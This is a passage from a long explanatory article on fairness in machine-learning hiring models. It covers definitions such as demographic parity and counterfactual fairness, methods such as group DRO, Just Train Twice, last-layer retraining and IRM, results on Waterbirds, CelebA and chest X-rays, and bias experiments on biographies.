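Some methods do have that effect. They train a model to build a representation, meaning an internal summary of each application, that contains no information about group membership. Let *R* be the representation, *Z* the group and *D* the decision, with *D* = 1 for selection. The model sees only *R*, so once *R* is known, *Z* has no further influence on *D*. Then

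P(D = 1 | Z = z) = Σᵣ P(D = 1 | R = r) · P(R = r | Z = z)

= Σᵣ P(D = 1 | R = r) · P(R = r)

= P(D = 1).

The second line uses independence to replace P(R = r | Z = z) with P(R = r). The result is the same for every group, so any model built on such a representation selects all groups at the same rate, a condition called demographic parity. The proof needs complete independence, so a method that only stops simple classifiers from predicting the group from *R* does not guarantee equal rates. A more complex model might still recover the group.

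Whether equal rates are desirable depends on why the groups differ. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 80 firefighter jobs, and a sound test shows that 60 of the men and 20 of the women are strong enough.

| Selection rule | Men selected | Women selected | Selected people who are strong enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result alone | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Best 40 of each sex | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Lottery | 40 | 40 | 32 |

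If a representation depends only on whether an applicant passed, the lottery is the only option, because any information about the result would also carry information about sex. Selecting the best 40 of each sex does better than the lottery. An applicant's rank within their own sex is independent of sex, but the employer has to know the applicant's sex to calculate it.

Both rules with equal rates reject men who could do the work. Choosing the best 40 of each sex rejects 20 such men and hires 20 women who could not do the work, which may harm the women too. Dwork and colleagues warn that a firm that fills its quota with unqualified members of a group, through malice or carelessness, creates a bad record for the group that seems to justify later discrimination.

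Now suppose that 60 of the women were strong enough, and a biased examiner failed 40 of them. Equal selection rates would then match the true rates, and the apparent loss of accuracy would come from checking the model against the examiner's false results. Dwork and colleagues mention another argument for comparing people within groups. If a group has had less access to training, its strongest members may score lower than another group's strongest members but have as much undeveloped potential. That argument is more persuasive for a graduate trainee than for a firefighter who must carry someone out of a building in the first week.

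An employer who wants to keep the strength test can aim for equalized odds instead, which requires equal selection rates for men and women with the same true outcome. Strong men and strong women must have the same chance of selection, and so must weak men and weak women. Selecting by test result alone satisfies this condition. Choosing the best 40 of each sex violates it, because every strong woman gets a post but only two-thirds of the strong men do. However, equalized odds relies on the recorded outcome, so if that outcome is a biased recruiter's decision, a model can satisfy the condition by copying the recruiter.

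### Counterfactual definitions and the direction of cause

Another family of definitions compares how a person is treated with how they would have been treated as a member of another group. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known of these, counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Among applicants with a given sex and a given set of qualifications, the employer must select the same share as it would have selected had their sex, and everything in their lives that depends on it, been different. This is stricter than unawareness because it covers the effects of sex on schooling, hobbies and career.

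It is not obvious what it means to change someone's sex or race while keeping them the same person. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that researchers sometimes avoid this problem by changing only what the decision-maker perceives, such as the name on an application.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, apply the same idea to any factor that a model should ignore. Let *X*(*z*) be the text that would have existed if the factor *Z* had taken the value *z*. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant if

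f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for every pair of values *z* and *z*′. When *Z* is a protected characteristic, they treat this as equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

A developer can't check this condition directly, because nobody can observe the résumé that a woman would have written had she been a man. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what an invariant model's scores must look like in ordinary data. That depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, and both can happen in hiring. If the label is a recruiter's past decision, the text helped cause it, because the recruiter read the résumé before deciding. If the label is the applicant's ability, it shaped what the applicant could write.

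An invariant model can use only the part of the résumé that gender does not affect. Suppose that ability shapes the résumé and happens to be associated with gender in the data. The part the model uses will then also be associated with gender, but only through ability. This association disappears among people of equal ability, so the model's scores should satisfy equalized odds.

If the label is the recruiter's decision, and some outside factor links gender to that decision, the neutral part of the résumé is unrelated to gender. The scores should then have the same distribution for men and women overall, which is demographic parity. Comparing only people who received the same decision would create a false association between gender and the neutral part of the résumé. For example, someone hired with a weak résumé probably had some other advantage, which may have been being a man.

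Equalized odds can be the right condition even when the text causes the label, if gender and the label are linked only because of how people were selected into the data. Employers often face a version of this selection problem because they have performance records only for the people they hired.

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, using the language model BERT. In one task, the model predicted whether readers would find a review helpful, where the text causes the label. In the other, it predicted whether the product was in the clothing category, where the label causes the text. In both, the model was supposed to ignore whether the review was positive or negative. The researchers penalized differences in the model's scores between positive and negative reviews, either overall or among reviews with the same label.

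The penalty that matched the direction of cause made the models more reliable when the link between sentiment and label changed, but somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. The mismatched penalty could backfire. On the clothing task, penalising overall differences made the models more sensitive to swapping positive adjectives for negative ones. The researchers knew the direction of cause in these product reviews in advance. An employer would find it harder to choose a penalty if its performance ratings reflect both an employee's ability and a manager's opinion of them.

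Counterfactual invariance also excludes the firefighters' test. Sex affects strength, so an invariant model cannot use strength, even though strength affects performance. Veitch and colleagues proved that an invariant model can discard such information even when it is useful everywhere the model might operate. This does not matter for the bird photographs, because the background does not affect what kind of bird it is.

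Path-specific fairness is a looser version that allows some routes of influence and blocks others. A fire service could let sex affect its decisions through measured strength but not through an applicant's name or hobbies. In an example from Nilforoshan and colleagues, a college accepts the effect of race on admission through academic preparation but rejects its effect through access to coaching for the test. A causal diagram cannot settle which routes are acceptable, so someone has to decide whether, for example, sex may lead to rejection through caring for children and the employment gap that results.

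### When causal rules leave everyone worse off

Nilforoshan and colleagues object that even a well-chosen causal rule can defeat its own purpose. They simulated 100,000 college applicants from two groups, one of which had fewer educational opportunities and so lower average preparation and test scores. The college knew only each applicant's race and test score. For each causal definition of fairness they tried, they found the best admissions policy that satisfied it. In every case, another policy with the same number of places admitted more students from the disadvantaged group and produced more graduates.

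Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy was a lottery. If the highest chance of admission is 70%, the rule requires that the applicants with that chance would also have averaged 70% had they belonged to the other group. They might have had any test score in that group, and nobody's chance is above 70%, so the average can reach 70% only if everyone in that group has exactly that chance. The same comparison then fixes everyone else's chance at 70%. With a limited number of places, the figure would be lower but still the same for all applicants.

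In the college admissions example, the path-specific rule, which blocked only the effect of race through test coaching, led to the same lottery. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection with race, the college could admit people by age but still not by test score.

The lottery result has exceptions. If race changed every applicant's score by the same number of points, the college could satisfy the rule by setting two cut-offs that many points apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. Some versions of path-specific fairness compare broader groups of applicants instead of people with identical records, and these do not require a lottery. But they are usually still subject to the more general theorem that, for almost every possible population, every policy satisfying the rule has an alternative that all the decision-makers considered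 would prefer.

A defender of causal rules can object that those decision-makers, in the college example, all want more graduates and are either neutral about diversity or in favour of it. None of them objects in principle to treating applicants differently by race. The better policies may also need a different cut-off for each group, which the law may not allow an employer to use. And the comparison assumes that the college can estimate each applicant's real chance of graduating, whereas employers often have only biased records.

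These replies defend causal rules as principles about how to treat people. They give no reason to expect the rules to help a disadvantaged group, though people often propose the rules for that purpose. Nilforoshan and colleagues would instead write the desired results, such as a more diverse intake, into the objective, although they admit that it is hard to estimate the effects of decisions and to find out what people want.

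### The cost of using fewer cues

Excluding cues also makes a model simpler. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) dispute the common assumption that simple models are fairer because they are easier to check. They consider applicants from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Applicants with the same features are equally productive whichever group they belong to, but fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that go with high productivity. A simple model, in their sense, puts applicants who match on some features into one class, ignores their other features, and gives everyone in the class the average score.

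In their main example, applicants are highly productive only if they have two features. Each group has 500 applicants. In the advantaged group, 450 have the first feature and 360 have both. In the disadvantaged group, 50 have the first feature and 10 have both.

An employer who checks both features gains nothing by knowing an applicant's group. If the employer checks only the first, 80% of the advantaged applicants who have it are highly productive, compared with 20% of the disadvantaged applicants who have it. Group membership then helps predict productivity, which gives an employer who wants the most productive staff a reason to mark disadvantaged applicants down. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this happens with every simplification that ignores group membership and merges people of different productivity.

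They also proved that for any simple rule, some more complex rule improves both the productivity of those selected and the share from the disadvantaged group. In the example, the employer could first admit the 10 disadvantaged applicants who have both features, and then continue as before. But adding information is not enough on its own. If the employer has 370 posts and fills them with everyone who has both features, only 10 of them, or 2.7%, go to the disadvantaged group. Choosing at random among people with the first feature would give that group 10%. The improved rule avoids this problem by using group membership in the disadvantaged group's favour.

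Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that their results depend on one definition of simplicity, and that there are other ways to make a model interpretable. The results also assume that the ignored features affect real productivity, so they are not a reason against removing the background from a bird photograph, or the word "women's" from a résumé if it has no bearing on the work.

Fairness theory does bear on cues like the employment gap. Agan and Starr ran a field experiment on "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks grew after the policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see a criminal record relied more on race to guess who had one.

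A trained model could react the same way. If gaps carry some information about performance and are more common among women, removing them makes sex more predictive. Training would then make the model rely more on proxies for sex, and the developer would have to steer it away from those too.

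## Experiments on benchmarks with a known unwanted cue

Researchers who test a method for steering a model away from a cue usually choose the cue themselves. They use a dataset in which the cue predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data. A model that relies on the cue will do badly on the test examples where the cue does not match the label.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset, the source of the bird example in earlier sections. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water. In the training images, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. In the test images, each kind appears equally often on both. The bird and the background together define four groups, with these numbers of training images:

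| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly but misclassify every image in the two small groups. Average accuracy would hide these errors, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell whether someone is blond, and the unwanted cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. CelebA is closer to hiring than Waterbirds is, because nobody planted the link between gender and hair colour, and gender is a protected characteristic. Unlike in hiring, however, anyone can check a label by looking at the picture.

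The table shows the percentage accuracy of ordinary training and three alternatives, as reported between 2019 and 2022 by the researchers who proposed the alternatives. A validation set is a set of examples that developers hold back from training and use to choose settings.

| Method | Cue labels required | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
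| Group distributionally robust optimisation | Training and validation sets | 97.0 → 93.5 | 63.7 → 91.4 | 94.9 → 92.9 | 47.8 → 88.9 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 97.3 → 93.3 | 72.6 → 86.7 | 95.6 → 88.0 | 47.2 → 81.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 98.1 → 94.2 | 74.9 → 92.9 | 95.3 → 91.3 | 46.9 → 88.3 |

Average accuracy falls in every case. The Waterbirds averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the background indicates the correct label 95% of the time, so a model that stops using the background gets some images wrong that it would have helped classify.

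### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of that average. Sagawa and colleagues' method, group DRO for short, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ),

where *L₁* to *Lₘ* are the average losses in the *m* groups. The training program keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each update by the weight of the example's group. The finished model does not need to know which group an example belongs to.

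In the résumé example, the word is the more accurate cue in training, but a model that relies on it is wrong about everyone in the two groups where the word is misleading. A model that relies on the work sample is right about 85% of people in each of the four groups, so group DRO would favour it, but margin control would not.

Large networks can fit every training image, if necessary by memorising the exceptions. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so weighting the groups differently has little effect. With standard settings, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as for ordinary training. It rose to 86.7% when Sagawa and colleagues made the penalty on large network weights 1,000 times stronger than usual, and to 88.3% when they instead stopped training after one pass through the data.

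On Waterbirds, a stronger regularisation penalty alone reduced the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 60.0% to 21.3%, because a model that cannot fit all the data loses accuracy on the small groups first. Nguyen (2022) notes in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that a model can overfit small groups even with group DRO.

The groups used in training don't have to be exactly right. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the true gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. An employer with imperfect records of a protected characteristic might therefore get much of the benefit.

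Group DRO needs some training examples that break the link between the cue and the label. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), removing the two small groups from the Waterbirds training data lowered its worst-group accuracy from 82.2% to 27.6%. An employer that has never hired a woman for a certain job has the same gap in its data, which reweighting cannot fill.

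### Just Train Twice

Labelling the cue in every training example is expensive. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) avoid this by using a first model's mistakes to find the examples where the cue is misleading. They train an ordinary model briefly and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model on the full dataset, with each of those examples repeated a set number of times.

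On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1% of its mistakes but only 1.2% of the training set. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that the first stage can fail if the model overfits, because it then makes few mistakes to collect.

The method's main weakness is that its results depend heavily on how its settings are chosen. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the method's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Ordinary training then had higher worst-group accuracy on both benchmarks, though its settings had been chosen by worst-group accuracy.

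The résumé example shows why the settings matter. The word is wrong for 10% of past hires, and a first model that relies on it gets exactly those people wrong. If the second model is trained on each of those people nine times, the word is right and wrong equally often, and only the work sample is informative. If it is trained on them twenty times, the word becomes evidence of poor performance. The right number depends on how reliable the unwanted cue is, which the developer cannot work out without knowing what the cue is.

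A small number of labels may be enough for this purpose. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 86.9% with a validation set of only 119 labelled images, though it dropped to 76.0% with half as many. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to know about the spurious correlation and define the groups, which may be difficult in real applications.

### Last-layer retraining

A typical network computes features from its input, and its last layer weighs them to reach an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network can learn the right features and then give them too little weight. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its matching background. Its worst-group accuracy on normal test images was 38.4%. When they replaced the test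 backgrounds with grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey.

One method trains the network in the ordinary way, discards the last layer, and fits a new one on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. This takes much less compute than retraining the whole network, and it did about as well as group DRO.

The Waterbirds network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it may already have been able to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on collages, each with a simple digit at the top and a harder image below. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks misclassified every collage in which the digit and image were mismatched, as expected from work on simplicity bias. Training a new last layer could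 still recover the harder cue when the lower image was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck.

In such cases the network may have lost the information before its last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes in their later layers. Retraining the classifier on features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

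Last-layer retraining also leaves information about the unwanted cue in the network's features. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) applied a related method to protected characteristics in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, knowing that the features would still contain this information. They froze the features, took pairs of people with the same label but different genders, and trained a new final classifier on the average of each pair's features. The averages contain less information about gender, so the classifier relies on it less. The paper reports much less discrimination with little loss of accuracy. In hiring, though, two people with the same label may not be equally able. If recruiters held women to a higher standard, the hired women in these pairs would be stronger candidates than the hired men.

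### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, require no labels for the unwanted cue. Their method, IRM, instead needs training data from several environments, such as different firms, in which the cue's reliability varies. It looks for features that the same final classifier can use optimally in every environment. The practical version minimises

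Σₑ [ Lₑ(f) + λ · (dLₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where *Lₑ* is the loss in environment *e*, *f* is the model's score and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The number *w* multiplies every score. If a multiplier slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in some environment, the model is too cautious or too confident there, and it incurs a penalty.

Suppose the résumé word predicts correctly for 90% of people at one firm and 80% at another, while the work sample predicts correctly for 85% at both. Of the two, only the work sample can produce a score with the right level of confidence at both firms.

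Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on the coloured digits that Pezeshki and colleagues later used for spectral decoupling. The two training environments differed in how often colour matched the label, and in the test images colour was usually misleading. A network trained in the ordinary way correctly classified 87.4% of training images and 17.1% of test images. A network trained with IRM correctly classified 70.8% and 66.9%, and one that saw only grey images correctly classified 73.5% and 73.0%.

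The practical version of invariant risk minimization does not always find the stable cue. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduced the problem to two yes-or-no inputs, one for shape and one for colour. In one case, shape is wrong 10% of the time in both environments, and colour is wrong 20% of the time in one and 25% in the other. A score that depends partly on colour can then have no penalty and still fit the training data better than one based on shape alone. More data would not help, because the penalty allows the wrong solution.

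Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of one dataset do not count as separate environments, because every cue is equally reliable in both. An employer would need records from firms, regions or years that differ in how reliable the unwanted cue is.

### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Waterbirds and CelebA are still standard tests. *SAGE* (2026) uses both, as does *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). Group DRO is still a common baseline, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) calls early-stopped Group DRO the method's most competitive variant. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts the methods it tests by whether they need group labels for training, only for validation, or not at all.

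Later experiments have often produced lower figures than the original papers. Mehta reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 73.8% for group DRO and 75.2% for last-layer retraining, compared with 91.4% and 92.9% in the original papers. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% for ordinary training, and the averages for robust methods ranged from 63% to 95%. These figures exclude 33 of 200 runs that fell below a minimum accuracy. The experiments also differed from the originals by refitting only the last layer and using a different evaluation set.

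Some of the spread therefore reflects differences in set-up. But a method's effect depends on details that a single published number does not show, and new papers often copy old numbers instead of rerunning the older methods. *SAGE*, for example, takes its numbers for Just Train Twice from the original paper.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often did poorly on others, and that some benchmarks do not meaningfully measure a method's performance. They advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem, which for a hiring model is unlikely to be one made of bird photographs.

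### Chest X-rays at other hospitals

Medical imaging offers a closer test of whether fairness and reliability go together, because hospitals differ in ways no researcher planned and many record their patients' age, sex and race.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, twelve choices of settings and three random seeds. The methods included group DRO and adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to identify a patient's group from the first network's features, and the first is trained to make this harder.

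The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often the model missed an illness. With ordinary training, the gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points. They also tested how well a simple classifier could predict each demographic attribute from a network's features. Networks for which the classifier was more accurate tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases the researchers highlight.

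On data from the hospital where they were trained, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap with similar overall accuracy. In some tasks, however, fairer models gave less reliable probabilities for some groups than for others.

Yang and colleagues then tested the same models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but fairness carried over less consistently. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between a model's fairness in Boston and its fairness elsewhere was negative in five and only weakly positive in three. The highest correlation was 0.98, for detecting fluid around the lungs with age as the attribute, and the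 negative ones included −0.50, for detecting a collapsed lung with sex and race.

A model's fairness, measured as the gap between two groups' error rates, may not carry over to a new hospital because the change can affect one rate more than the other. One model trained in California wrongly declared sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate. When the researchers tested it in Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

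The study also gives some support to steering. The researchers compared ways of choosing a model for other hospitals using only data from the training hospital. Choosing the model whose features revealed least about patients' demographics led to smaller gaps at the other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the training hospital. Among the training methods, adversarial training did best on average. These results suggest that fairness transfers better to new hospitals when it comes from removing the cue than from equalising error rates, but they do not show that removing the cue made diagnoses there more accurate.

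Two other studies fit this pattern. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that training on altered copies of medical images improved fairness and made race and other demographics harder to detect. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a large general-purpose model for chest X-rays encoded much more demographic information than radiologists could detect, and had larger fairness gaps than the radiologists.

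However, removing the cue is not always right. Sex affects the risk of some diseases, such as breast cancer, and Yang and colleagues say that in such cases a model should rely on sex as much as its true effect warrants.

### The claim that the problems are equivalent

Mehta's framework treats unfairness, spurious correlation and distribution shift as one problem. If they are, a method that worked on bird photographs should also work on job applicants. The framework uses the measure of bias described earlier, the information that a model's decision carries about an attribute among people with the same label. The main theorem is that if a model's bias differs by at most *ε* between two problems with the same kind of input, its worst-group accuracy differs by at most a multiple of √*ε*/*η*, where *η* measures how much the inputs in the two problems overlap.

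A simple case contradicts this. Suppose a work sample predicts performance correctly for 90% of people at one firm and 60% at another, and equally well for men and women at both. A model that follows the work sample has no bias at either firm, so *ε* is zero and the theorem implies equal worst-group accuracy. But worst-group accuracy is 90% at the first firm and 60% at the second. The overlap is 0.7, far above the 0.2 or so at which Mehta expects the equivalence to fail. The theorem leaves out how well the legitimate cue predicts performance, which can differ between firms even if the bias does not.

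A second formula converts a spurious correlation into an equivalent imbalance between groups:

r ≈ (1 + α)/(1 − α) · P(Y = 1)/P(Y = 0).

Here *α* is the difference between the two labels in how common the attribute is, and *r* is the ratio of the two labels among people who have the attribute. The formula works for Waterbirds, where the background is equally reliable for both kinds of bird. For CelebA, it implies about 14 non-blond men for each blond man, but the training set has more than 40.

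Mehta's experiments give the theory little support, even though the paper reports that its predictions were accurate to within one percentage point. The experiments pair datasets with quite different inputs, such as celebrity photographs and census records, and the theorem does not cover such pairs. For the photographs and census records, the paper reports a difference in worst-group accuracy of 3.7 percentage points, but its results for ordinary training differ by 24 points (47.2% on the photographs and 71.2% on the census records).

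Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 71.2% to 78.9% on the census records, where the task is to predict income and the protected characteristic is gender. The same method can therefore help with both spurious cues and protected characteristics, even if the two problems are not equivalent.

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, reviewed 415 papers and found that researchers often confuse two kinds of bias: lower accuracy for some groups than for others, and decisions that depend on group membership. The firefighters' test shows the difference, because selecting by the test result alone is equally accurate for men and women but selects three times as many men as women. A model with high worst-group accuracy may therefore still select men and women at different rates.

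### Using these methods in hiring

An employer could test a training method by planting a cue in its own data. For example, it could add a meaningless phrase to the résumés of 95% of good performers and 5% of the rest, train a model on them, and then test it on résumés with the pattern reversed. If the model still relied on the phrase, the method would have failed on an easy case, and the employer would have good reason to distrust it on harder ones.

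A pass would be less informative, because the employer knew what to look for. Employers have no complete list of the unwanted cues in real résumés, and labelling many cues soon becomes impractical because the number of groups doubles with each yes-or-no cue. The 25 weak signs of sex in the earlier example, together with the label, would define more than 67 million groups. An employer with records of applicants' sex can group people by sex instead, but that would not keep the model from using spurious cues unrelated to sex.

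The groups may also be too small to measure accuracy reliably. If the rarest group made up the same share of an employer's data as waterbirds on land do in Waterbirds, 1,000 past hires would include about 12 people from it, and one mistake would change the measured accuracy for that group by 8 percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the backgrounds in their validation and test sets, which they could do because they made the images themselves.

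Using any of these benchmarks also means assuming that the test labels are correct. In the earlier example, 100 women applied to be firefighters and 60 were strong enough, but the biased examiner failed 40 of those 60 along with the 40 who were not strong enough. The records therefore show 80 women failing. A model that recognised strength perfectly would pass 40 of those 80, so its accuracy on the group recorded as failing would appear to be 50%. A model that copied the examiner would score 100%, so a developer who chose between them by worst-group accuracy would choose the biased model.

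## Experiments on biographies and real applications

A biography or job application can reveal a person's gender in dozens of places, and nobody has a complete list of them. Experiments on these documents test whether a model stops using gender once developers remove the signs they know about. This is a harder test than experiments on bird photographs, where each image has one background that an experimenter can swap for another.

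### Predicting occupations from biographies

For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 short English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. They removed the opening sentence, which stated the person's occupation (for example, "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse"), and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They inferred gender from the pronouns "he" and "she". The task is similar to what recruiters do when they search the web for candidates, but it is simpler than hiring because the label is the occupation stated in the biography, not a recruiter's judgement.

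The researchers built three kinds of classifier. One recorded which words appeared, one averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words' meanings), and one was a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence. They trained each on the full text and again on scrubbed text, with first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" deleted.

With the full text, the classifiers tended to miss people in the minority gender for their occupation. The word-list classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those the classifier recognised. If a second classifier with the same rates screened only those recognised surgeons, women's share would fall to about 9.2%.

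To measure the pattern, De-Arteaga and colleagues took the difference between women's and men's recognition rates in each occupation and correlated it with women's share of that occupation:

| Classifier | Full text | Scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Scrubbing narrowed the gender gaps and left overall accuracy about the same. But some occupations still had large gaps, and the gaps still correlated with the gender balance of the occupation.

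The scrubbed text still contained information about gender. The researchers drew a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, so that occupation gave no clue. From the scrubbed biographies, a word-list classifier identified gender correctly 65.5% of the time and a recurrent network 68.2%. Too many words correlated with gender to delete them all. When the researchers trained the occupation network on scrubbed text, it gave more weight to proxies for gender, such as "women" and "husband", than it did when pronouns were available.

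The network trained on scrubbed text also gave much more weight to "she" when the researchers left pronouns in the test biographies, although it had never seen that word in training. They attribute this to word embeddings, which let a network apply what it has learned about one word to related words. An employer who scrubs the training data but not new applications could therefore make the problem worse.

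Gender is not always a strong cue in this dataset. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) used the dataset to test invariant risk minimisation, with a link between gender and profession that held in the training data and reversed in the test data. Profession-specific vocabulary predicted the label so well that the researchers had to corrupt a quarter of the training labels to make gender comparably predictive. Hiring models rarely have such reliable cues, because few phrases identify a good employee as well as "RN" identifies a nurse.

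### Social norm bias

A model corrected to close the gap between men and women can still treat some women differently from others. *Social Norm Bias* (Cheng et al., 2021) used the *Bias in Bios* biographies to study which women a corrected model identifies correctly. It defines social norm bias as an association between a model's predictions and how closely people conform to the norms of a group. According to *Algorithms for Hiring*, an article from De-Arteaga's business school, Texas McCombs, the algorithm associated the word "empowerment" with women, and female surgeons who used it were less likely to be identified as surgeons.

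To measure this, the researchers first trained a separate model to tell women's scrubbed biographies from men's, weighting the genders equally within each occupation. This model's score indicates how feminine a biography reads. Then, among the women in each occupation, they correlated this score with the probability that the occupation classifier gave to the correct occupation. A negative correlation for surgeons means that the classifier is more confident about female surgeons whose biographies read as masculine. Finally, they correlated these figures with women's share of each occupation. A result near 1 means that the more male-dominated the occupation, the more the classifier favours women whose biographies read as masculine, and zero means no such pattern.

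They also repeated the measurement without job-related words, since a classifier can reasonably use "computer" to recognise a software engineer even if the word appears more often in men's biographies. These are the results for four corrections to the classifier based on word embeddings:

| Correction | Gender gap in recognition | Social norm bias | Social norm bias without job-related words |
|---|---|---|---|
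| Reweighting the training data | 0.061 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Separate cut-offs for men and women | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Fairness constraint during training | 0.035 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial training | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

Separate cut-offs eliminated the gender gap but had no effect on social norm bias, because they do not change how the model ranks women against one another. Lipton and colleagues counted keeping this ranking as an advantage in their hair-length example, where the original ranking used only experience. But if the original ranking favours women who write like men, separate cut-offs preserve that bias.

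Adversarial training had the least social norm bias but the largest gender gap, so an employer who checked only one measure could choose a method that does badly on the other. The results support changing what the model learns over adjusting its decisions afterwards, at least for social norm bias.

The evidence is weaker for more advanced models. With BERT, social norm bias was 0.46 under separate cut-offs and fell close to zero when the researchers excluded job-related words. They did not report adversarial training for BERT. The measure describes how consistent the pattern is across occupations, not how many women a classifier misses because of it.

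### Deleting a classifier's internal features by hand

Scrubbing edits the text, whereas SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), removes gender from a classifier's internal values. The researchers tested it with a training set that contained only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the label perfectly, and reweighting could not help because there were no counterexamples to give more weight. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

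The classifier was a linear model that took the internal values of Pythia-70M, a small language model, as input. A single unit in a language model is hard to interpret because it usually responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the internal values as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature tends to respond to something a person can recognise, such as words about nursing.

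SHIFT then proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep the ones that matter. Here there were 67.
2. Have a person inspect each one, by looking at the texts that activate it and the words whose probability it changes.
3. Set the features that the person judges irrelevant to zero. The researchers rejected 55, including one that responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née".
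4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same data, with those features still at zero.

The table gives percentages on the balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50% means the classifier did not use gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group, profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
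| After deleting 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After deletion and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

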